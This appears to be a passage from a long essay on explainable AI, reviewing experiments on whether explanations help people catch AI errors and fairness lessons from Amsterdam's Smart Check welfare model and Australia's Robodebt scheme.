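*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analyses the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged 15 students, first alone and then after seeing an AI's suggestion. Most also saw an explanation of which facts about the student had most influenced the suggestion. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the answer that went against both the data and the AI. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow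 the instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The hidden instruction was a harsh test because the AI agreed with every participant's first choice on that student, which gave them little reason to read on. The researchers later thought they had hidden it too well. Participants generally spent about 46% less time on the AI's advice when it matched their own view. Even brief reading helped them, as their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, close to the AI's own 73%. But people who read explanations only when they disagree with the AI are unlikely to catch a mistake they share with it.

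Training in data science does not seem to solve the problem. Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists used two interpretability tools, SHAP and the InterpretML version of additive models. The data scientists over-trusted and misused both, according to *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023), describing what is probably the same study, adds that over-trust was especially common with widely used tools. It also warns that people who have spent a long time building a model are more inclined to accept an explanation that fits their existing beliefs.

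Johnson and colleagues cited this evidence to support their warning about ethical guarantees. An additive model's graphs show exactly what the model computes, so the over-trust cannot come only from unfaithful explanations.

### Whether understanding a model helps people notice its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two inputs or eight. Some saw a "clear" model, which showed the weight on each input, and others saw a black box. The researchers built the models to give the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

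People who saw the clear two-input model were much better at guessing what it would predict. Average guessing errors differed by as much as $129,000 between groups, for apartments that sold for about $1.2 million on average. By that measure the clear model was easier to understand, but participants did not follow its predictions any more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

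The study also included a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and predicted a price of $1.5 million, which was far too high. Anyone who could see the weight on bathrooms had enough information to spot the error. But in the first experiment, people shown the clear two-input model estimated $1.48 million on average, and people with clear models generally stayed closer to the mistaken price than people with black-box models.

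| Experiment | Participants | Design | Effect of a clear model on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices; participants first guessed the model's prediction | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices scaled down to typical US levels | Less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants priced every apartment before seeing the model | No difference found |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing step; half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Less correction without the warning, no difference with it |

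The effects were modest, at about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second and fourth, based on a rough conversion of the test statistics. The most likely explanation is that the displayed weights drew people's attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants had already looked closely at each apartment before they saw the model. In the fourth, a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the disadvantage, although it contained no information about how the model worked.

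These participants were not property experts, and an expert might have noticed the bathrooms anyway. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, describes an experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested experts in a different field. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose the causes of respiratory failure in real cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model and from deliberately biased ones, and half of them also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

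| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Showing the heat maps recovered 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy clinicians lost by using the model. This improvement was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A worthwhile benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

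Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to know how to read a heat map before they can judge what it shows. A bright patch on a collarbone might mean the model is using the patient's age, or it might be noise. This is a problem for regulators, because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

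Explanations can raise average accuracy without helping people detect the AI's errors. In an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions and were paid for accuracy. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong, because they made the students more willing to follow whatever the AI recommended.

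If these two effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 52% of the time (4.6 / 8.9). For a hospital whose AI is right in 90% of cases, the average gain would be:

0.9 × 4.3 − 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ 3.4 points

Explanations can improve diagnoses on average but make them worse for some patients. If the AI is right for 95% of one group of patients and only 50% of another, the same explanations would raise diagnostic accuracy by about 3.9 points for the first group and slightly lower it for the second. A hospital could truthfully report that explanations had improved its diagnoses, even though they had widened the gap between the groups.

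Explanations written by a language model have had a similar effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without the explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points because most of the advice was correct.

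The researchers also showed some participants two separate verdicts from the model, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. They had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was equally accurate whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Participants still treated agreement as confirmation, and disagreement did not change their decisions. Those who saw the separate verdicts overrode 35.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for those who did not.

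Overriding the advice was not a reliable safeguard either. Participants rejected 30.5% of the advice, and about two thirds of what they rejected was correct. The group with the most information, which saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts, was right 66.9% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time by accepting all the advice.

In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), whom Mishra and colleagues cite, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. People often do better with AI advice than without it, but this finding is a reason to doubt that adding a human reviewer will combine the strengths of person and AI. Another meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite found that AI assistance improved performance, but that explaining the predictions brought no further improvement.

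### Separating over-reliance from reasonable trust

Counting every acceptance of a wrong output as over-reliance can be unfair to the user. If a model is right 90% of the time and nothing distinguishes the other 10% of cases, accepting all its outputs may be the best anyone can do. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define a person's level of reliance over the cases where the AI and the person's own first judgement differ:

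γ = P(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 X-rays, and exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 80% of the 60 sharp images but only 30% of the 40 blurred ones. The doctor pays no attention to whether the image is sharp and follows the AI 80 times, so γ is 80%.

| Strategy | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
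| R₀: always follow the AI, which beats always following the doctor | 60 |
| R: follow the AI on sharp images and the doctor on blurred ones | 76 |
| Rₘ: follow the AI 80 times, choosing the best 80 cases | 68 |
| B: follow the AI 80 times, regardless of sharpness | 56 |

R is the rational benchmark, the best score anyone could expect with this information. Guo and colleagues use the difference between R and R₀ as their unit, here 16 decisions, and divide the doctor's shortfall into two parts:

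- Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀) = 8 / 16 = 0.50
- Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀) = 12 / 16 = 0.75

Following the AI too often hurts the doctor's performance, but following it in the wrong cases hurts it more. Even an ideal doctor would accept 12 wrong outputs on the sharp images. The usual measure would count all 12 as over-reliance, even though the doctor had no way to tell that they were wrong.

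Guo and colleagues applied this method to earlier experiments and changed the interpretation of some results. In one experiment, Bansal and colleagues had given people AI advice on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and suspected that explanations led to over-reliance. The participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling such people to trust the AI less would not help much, because they need a way to tell good advice from bad.

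In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgements. People who learned the AI's overall accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it than people who saw heat maps. Guo and colleagues suggest explaining where an AI tends to be right, as well as how it reaches its outputs, which is what LIME and SHAP explain. They point out that an ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from an explanation, because it only repackages information already in the case and the AI's output. Explanations can still help real people by making that information easier to use.

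*On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) found that interpretable models could lead people to rely on them too much, and that the amount of over-reliance varied between models that seemed equally interpretable. The study compared decisions that people made with a black-box model and with interpretable ones. It took account of people's prior beliefs and measured reliance against what was reasonable given the available information.

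*What do we even know about interpretability?*, by Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, describes a related experiment that presented one model in two readable forms. For example, a hospital might admit patients who have at least two of three symptoms. It could write this rule as a score, with one point per symptom and admission at two points, or as a list: fever and cough, fever and breathlessness, or cough and breathlessness. Both forms always give the same answer. In the experiment, people relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers made the score look more complicated by using weights that weren't whole numbers, people behaved much as they did with the list. The simple arithmetic may have made the score seem more trustworthy than it was.

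Skirzynski and colleagues conclude that transparency is currently "counterproductive" for appropriate reliance. That seems too strong as a general rule, since Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no overall increase in how closely people followed clear models. But the results do count against the common hope that people will rely on interpretable models sensibly because they can see how the models work.

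### When explanations make checking easier

The most encouraging results come from tasks where a person can use the explanation to check the answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In a simplified version of this account, a person checks an output when

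q × v > c

where q is the chance that the output is wrong, v is the value of catching an error and c is the effort of checking. If an AI is wrong 20% of the time and each error costs a dollar, a check is worth up to 20 cents of effort. A good explanation lowers c.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path did not reduce over-reliance in small mazes or, contrary to the researchers' prediction, in medium ones. It did reduce over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. In further studies, participants over-relied on the AI less when the explanation was easier to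 check and when correct answers earned more money.

Over-reliance is therefore not inevitable. But the highlighted path is an unusually good explanation because, unlike a heat map of a job applicant's face, it contains the evidence for the answer. Anyone who sees the path cross a wall knows that it doesn't show a way out.

Written arguments from language models can be more like the maze path, depending on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

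| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Only the group that saw them did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had 20 people, but the difference in accuracy was large and statistically significant. Participants still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

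The same approach did not work on visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing panel in a pattern. In a study of 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In a larger study of the puzzles, people who saw a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance. One likely reason for the difference from LSAT questions is that readers can compare a verbal argument directly with the question's text. To check a verbal account of a visual pattern, they have to translate it back into shapes, which may be as hard as solving the puzzle.

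Checkable details also seem to matter in other written answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large controlled experiment from 2025, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*. Explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources or the explanations contradicted themselves. A reader can check a source or notice a contradiction without knowing how the model works. Better language models will probably contradict themselves less often, even when they are wrong, which would leave readers with fewer signs of error.

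Designers can make people think before they accept advice, for example by delaying the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance. But the measures also made people reject more correct advice, so they did not perform significantly better than people working without AI. Participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to which design works.

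Explanations are most likely to help when people can use them to check the model's answer with less effort than working it out themselves. People also need a reason to make that effort. An explanation that only describes the model's reasoning meets neither condition unless the user already knows what good reasoning about the case looks like.

### Understanding a biased model and trusting it

People can also use explanations to decide whether to trust a model at all. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, studied this by showing 818 people, few of them experts in machine learning, explanations of a model that recommended loans. The model had learned from data that labeled 31% of men but only 11% of women as deserving a loan. Each participant saw seven scenarios. In one of them, the model had approved one applicant and rejected another who differed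 only in sex.

The researchers first compared six ways of displaying explanations, including LIME and two SHAP charts. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28), apparently because they were more likely to notice its bias. After the researchers controlled for perceived bias, understanding had no significant relationship with trust. This is a success for explanations, because people should trust a biased model less.

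Controlled changes to the displays and the model supported this interpretation. Showing each input's effect explicitly helped people detect the bias (an effect of 0.22 standard deviations), and making the model fairer increased trust (0.44). But trust also rose by 0.19 standard deviations when the researchers left the model as it was and changed the display so that people noticed the bias less, while understanding individual decisions almost as well. A lender could therefore gain customers' trust by redesigning its charts instead of fixing its model, which would probably be cheaper. Johnson and colleagues had warned that developers could exploit explanations in this way.

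Sex was one of only five inputs in the loan model, so the bias was fairly easy to see. It would have been harder to notice if the model had used a proxy such as postcode instead. Kaufman and colleagues also measured trust with questionnaires, and what people say about a model can differ from how they use it. In the first apartment experiment, people said they had more confidence in the clear two-input model than in the eight-input black box, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely.

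### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most of this evidence comes from people doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured over- or under-reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices. Methods of improving reliance, including explanations, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. An experienced radiologist may spot a bad explanation that a novice would accept. The results from Jabbour and colleagues are a reason not to assume this, but their clinicians were judging written cases rather than treating real patients.

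The models in these experiments also make far more mistakes than many organisations would tolerate. Researchers typically set accuracy between 60% and 80% so that participants encounter enough errors to study. If catching an error is worth a dollar, lowering the error rate from 20% to 1% cuts the average value of a check from 20 cents to one cent, and people may reasonably stop checking. Higher stakes would give them more reason to check, as in a hospital, where an error can do far more damage. These experiments therefore can't settle how people will respond to errors that are rare and serious.

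Behaviour also changes with repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They divide the total effect of a tool at a given time into an immediate effect, which is what it does for someone using it for the first time, and a habituation effect, which comes from having used it before:

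total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose a new explanation screen raises doctors' accuracy by four points at first, but after six months they have stopped reading it and accept more of the AI's mistakes. If this habituation effect lowers accuracy by five points, doctors end up one point less accurate than they would be without the tool, while a one-day experiment would have shown a gain of four. Habituation could also raise accuracy, if doctors gradually learn which outputs to distrust. Wang and Baiocchi define a separate "skilling" effect, which is the difference in decision quality between people who lose the tool after using it for a while and people who never had it.

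Laboratory studies may also exaggerate over-reliance. Participants who judge dozens of similar cases in a row can become careless, while a doctor who consults an AI twice a day might not. The experiments let every participant reject the AI's advice, but an employee who spots an error may need a manager's permission to reject it, or may have to explain the decision afterwards.

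## Putting an interpretable model into use

An organisation that starts using a model has to choose the score at which it will act, and the people it scores may differ from those in the training data. Most of the experiments on AI advice avoided these problems because the researchers had fixed the model and picked the cases in advance. Amsterdam faced both problems in 2023, when it tested a model called Smart Check on welfare applicants.

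The city had done much of what critics of opaque models recommend. It chose a model people could read, tested it for bias, consulted welfare recipients and gave its code to journalists, but still abandoned Smart Check before the end of the year.

### What the city built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that investigators could look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people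 from facing debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Officials also wanted to avoid another scandal. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned in 2021.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model that gives each input its own curve. Its 15 inputs included previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and its developers tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56 as worth investigating.

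The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by investigative journalists, describes two weaknesses in these data. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. In addition, more than half of the training examples were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

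According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

### The welfare recipients' objections

In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff explained the data, the model and the bias tests, and answered questions. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

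The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections from the council. The council considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of risk. It thought processing so much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities was disproportionate, and in its letter it put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. It also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

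The developers responded by removing age and some other inputs. That dealt with the first objection, but the second would apply to any model that used the same kind of data for the same purpose. The council stopped taking part. One of its members, Anke van der Vliet, said they had distrusted the system from the start.

Other critics also objected to the purpose. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. An explainable boosting machine could be used for that too. In June, van Trigt (2026) reported in *Amnesty International* that Amnesty now wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, however they work.

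Wider evidence suggests that these attitudes are hard to change. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly.

### The first test and the correction

Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

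The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers' bias differed from the model's. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much weight each training example carried. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled that way. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as about 0.83, the labelled applicants in each group count as 50 people. The developers would adjust the weights of the remaining applicants in the opposite direction, so that each group still adds up to 100. After reweighting, nationality is no longer correlated with the label, so inputs that stand in for nationality are less useful for predicting it.

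The new version was as readable as the old one. Its curves showed how each input counted, but not that the city had changed the weights or which groups it had tried to protect. After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants in the test data had almost the same share of wrongful flags. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The developers had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents, whom the first version already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared relatively worse after the change. De Zwart had warned of a similar problem that the city would find hard to detect. A model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

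### The pilot

The city tried the corrected model on real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%), according to the Dutch law journal article *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025).

Lighthouse Reports concluded that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations, and that flagged applications were barely more likely than before to deserve one. The bias had also changed direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

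The city gives a more favourable account, reporting that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two methods on the same applications and had to rely on earlier cases for any comparison with caseworkers.

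The pilot's small size may explain why the city called the bias analysis inconclusive. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% difference would mean about 112 wrongful flags for women and 92 for men. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. The true numbers may differ, but a pilot of this size could not have ruled out a moderate bias in either direction.

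The published analysis has other limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them and returned the totals. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. But the city could not reproduce its original division of the data into training and test sets, and some results for the corrected model differed from the city's own bias report by more than rounding would explain. The model's misses are also hard to count, because an error in an unflagged application would probably have gone unrecorded unless staff referred the application for investigation anyway.

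### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced that he was stopping it because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

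Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and others on the team wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. They might then have learned whether the bias was real, but welfare applicants would have borne the risk in the meantime.

Çapkurt points out that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, so the question is how much is acceptable. The city also went back to a process that its own tests had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this return to the old process "a bit like no decision". If the standard was certainty about discrimination, the caseworkers did not meet it either. De Zwart's second argument, that a new system that processes more personal data should at least show a clear benefit, is stronger because it doesn't need that standard. On the journalists' figures, Smart Check had not shown such a benefit.

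### One model, two findings of unfairness

Lighthouse Reports published detailed figures for the model before its correction, and they support opposite complaints.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
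| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model was much more likely to flag those who were not Dutch. But when it flagged a Dutch applicant, it was more likely to be wrong than when it flagged a non-Dutch applicant.

Both are true because the groups had different base rates, meaning the share of applicants recorded as worth investigating. The published figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, about 177 of them wrongly. Those 177 are a large share of the 403 applicants who had nothing to investigate, but a smaller share of the 530 who were flagged. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, 530 had nothing to investigate, and the model flagged 346, 137 of them wrongly.

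A different model could not have removed the conflict unless it made no errors. Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of true cases that the model catches and f its false positive rate. Then:

false discovery rate = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + tp]

Suppose a model catches half of the true cases in each group and wrongly flags 30% of everyone else. Per 1,000 applicants, it gives:

- Dutch, with a base rate of 47%: 235 correct flags and 159 wrong ones, so 40% of flags are wrong.
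- Non-Dutch, with a base rate of 60%: 300 correct flags and 120 wrong ones, so 29% of flags are wrong.

The model has the same error rates in both groups, but its flags are wrong more often for Dutch applicants than for non-Dutch applicants. A developer could equalise these false discovery rates without changing the false positive rates by having the model catch only about 30% of the true cases among non-Dutch applicants. The city would then overlook far more errors by non-Dutch applicants than by Dutch applicants, which is also unequal treatment.

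The city had chosen the measure in the second row of the table, wrongful flags as a share of everyone in the group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It argued that using the false discovery rate would focus too narrowly on efficiency. The city's aim is reasonable, but when base rates differ, equalizing this measure gives people with equally faultless applications different risks of being flagged. To wrongly flag 15% of each group, a model would need a false positive rate of 28% for Dutch applicants and 38% for non-Dutch ones.

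Measures of bias cannot all be equal across groups at once when base rates differ and the model makes errors. Lighthouse Reports overstates this limit by comparing the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps together. The trade-off did occur in Amsterdam, where the correction reduced the gap in false positive rates but the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially.

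The base rates may be wrong, because they come from labels that city staff assigned. If staff were more likely to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some flags counted as correct were mistakes, and the false discovery rate of 33.33% would be too low. Someone who read all 15 curves would not learn which measure the city had chosen, whether the choice was right or how much to trust the labels.

### When the population changes

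The same arithmetic causes problems when an organisation trains a model on one population and uses it on another. Suppose a model catches 60% of true cases and wrongly flags 30% of everyone else. The table shows the results for 1,000 people at three base rates.

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 33% |
| 7% | 42 | 279 | 87% |
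| 3% | 18 | 291 | 94% |

In all three populations, the model gives people with the same inputs the same score for the same reasons. An investigator could reasonably take a flag seriously in the first population, but should expect most flags in the other two to be false alarms.

The error rates in the table are invented, so it does not show how often Smart Check was wrong. The 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, since nobody knows how many people deserved investigation. But more than half of the cases in the training data were investigation-worthy, and the share was probably much lower in the population on which the city used the model. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold of 0.56 had been too low for the pilot.

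Suppose that a score of 0.56 really meant a 56% chance in the old population, which had a base rate of 50%. Suppose also that true cases have the same mix of characteristics in the new population as in the old, and that the same holds for everyone else. If the base rate falls to 7%, the odds attached to every score shrink by a factor of about 13, so a score of 0.56 then means a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have to raise the threshold to about 0.94.

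In an additive model, a developer can make the same correction by subtracting about 2.6 from the baseline, on the log-odds scale, and leaving every curve unchanged. A readable model makes this correction easy to make and check, but the developer has to get the new base rate from a source other than the model.

The second assumption is doubtful in Amsterdam. Most people in the training data had presumably already attracted suspicion, so even those who had done nothing wrong may have differed from ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would also miss more true cases, so the city would have had to decide how many needless home visits to accept for each additional error detected. Raising the threshold might not have corrected the new bias against women and Dutch applicants either, and Lighthouse Reports could not establish what caused that bias.

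### What interpretability contributed

Because the city disclosed the inputs, the Participation Council could object to specific ones, and the city removed year of birth as a result. This did not depend much on the type of model, since a developer can also list the inputs to an opaque one. Because the model was interpretable, the city could also show how each input affected the score. The journalists used the model to see how Smart Check would score a hypothetical applicant.

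Staff used the explanations too. According to Çapkurt, employees who checked flagged applications followed a list of six questions, including whether the three data points that mattered most to the model clearly indicated that something was wrong. Employees could compare these data points with the file, so they were more like the highlighted path through a maze than a heat map of a face.

Officials using the national model for childcare benefits had known only that an application was high-risk, not why. Some told the consultancy PwC that they might have searched the parents' documents extra carefully for something to confirm the score. Smart Check's explanations could at least help an employee see that a flag had a weak basis. It is unclear how often this happened, or whether the city gave applicants the same explanations.

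However, the city and the journalists found the bias by comparing outcomes between groups, not by reading the model. They used information about nationality and gender that the model did not contain, and could have made the same comparison with an opaque model.

### Robodebt

Australia had already shown how much harm a far simpler calculation could do. From 2015 to 2019, its welfare agency pursued people for overpaid benefits in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme involved no machine learning. Its central rule, in the usual case of a full year's income, was:

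income per fortnight = income for the year / 26

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The agency compared people's reported earnings with annual figures from the tax office and asked them to explain any discrepancy. If they did not reply or could not produce the evidence, the agency often assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight and calculated a debt on that basis.

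The rule works for someone with a steady wage. But suppose a woman earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing, then loses her job and correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13. Her income for the year is 13,000 dollars, so the rule assigns her 500 dollars in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100, the agency concludes that it overpaid her by 200 dollars a fortnight and bills her for 2,600 dollars, although she owes nothing.

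Students, casual workers and people moving in and out of jobs were especially exposed to this error. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully raised at least A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The law required the agency to use people's actual earnings in each fortnight, and an average could not by itself prove a debt. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the proposal did not fit the legislation, but the scheme went ahead. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after learning of alleged debts.

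The scheme also reversed the burden of proof in practice. The government should have had to prove that a person owed money, but the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old from employers that had since closed.

Many recipients did not realise that the agency had averaged their income, and a clearer letter would have helped some of them to object. But officials could already read the rule, and the woman in the example would still have been missing her payslips even if she had known it.

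## What an explanation gives the person affected

The woman with the missing payslips would probably still have wanted to know how the agency arrived at her debt. She might have felt entitled to the truth whether or not she could use it, or she might have hoped to find a mistake and appeal. These reasons set different standards. Under the first, an explanation only has to be true and understandable. Under the second, institutions owe people an explanation only for what they can do with it, so it has to be useful, and an institution that achieves the same ends in another way may not need to explain at all.

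### Explanation for its own sake

Suppose two patients need a kidney and a hospital has only one. The hospital follows a fair procedure without error, and the patient who doesn't get the kidney has no grounds for appeal and can't change anything that counted against him. Most people would still think his doctor should tell him why he wasn't chosen. Giving him reasons treats him as someone who can understand and judge what others do to him, which seems valuable even when he can't use them to change anything.

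A good explanation can accompany a serious wrong. An employer who tells an applicant that the firm doesn't hire women has given her a clear, true and complete explanation. The firm has met its duty to explain but violated its duty not to discriminate. The duty to explain can also conflict with other duties. A college might give a rejected student the most information by showing her the files of the students it admitted, but those students have a right to privacy. Even if institutions owe explanations for their own sake, explaining is therefore only one of their duties.

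### Acting for oneself within an institution

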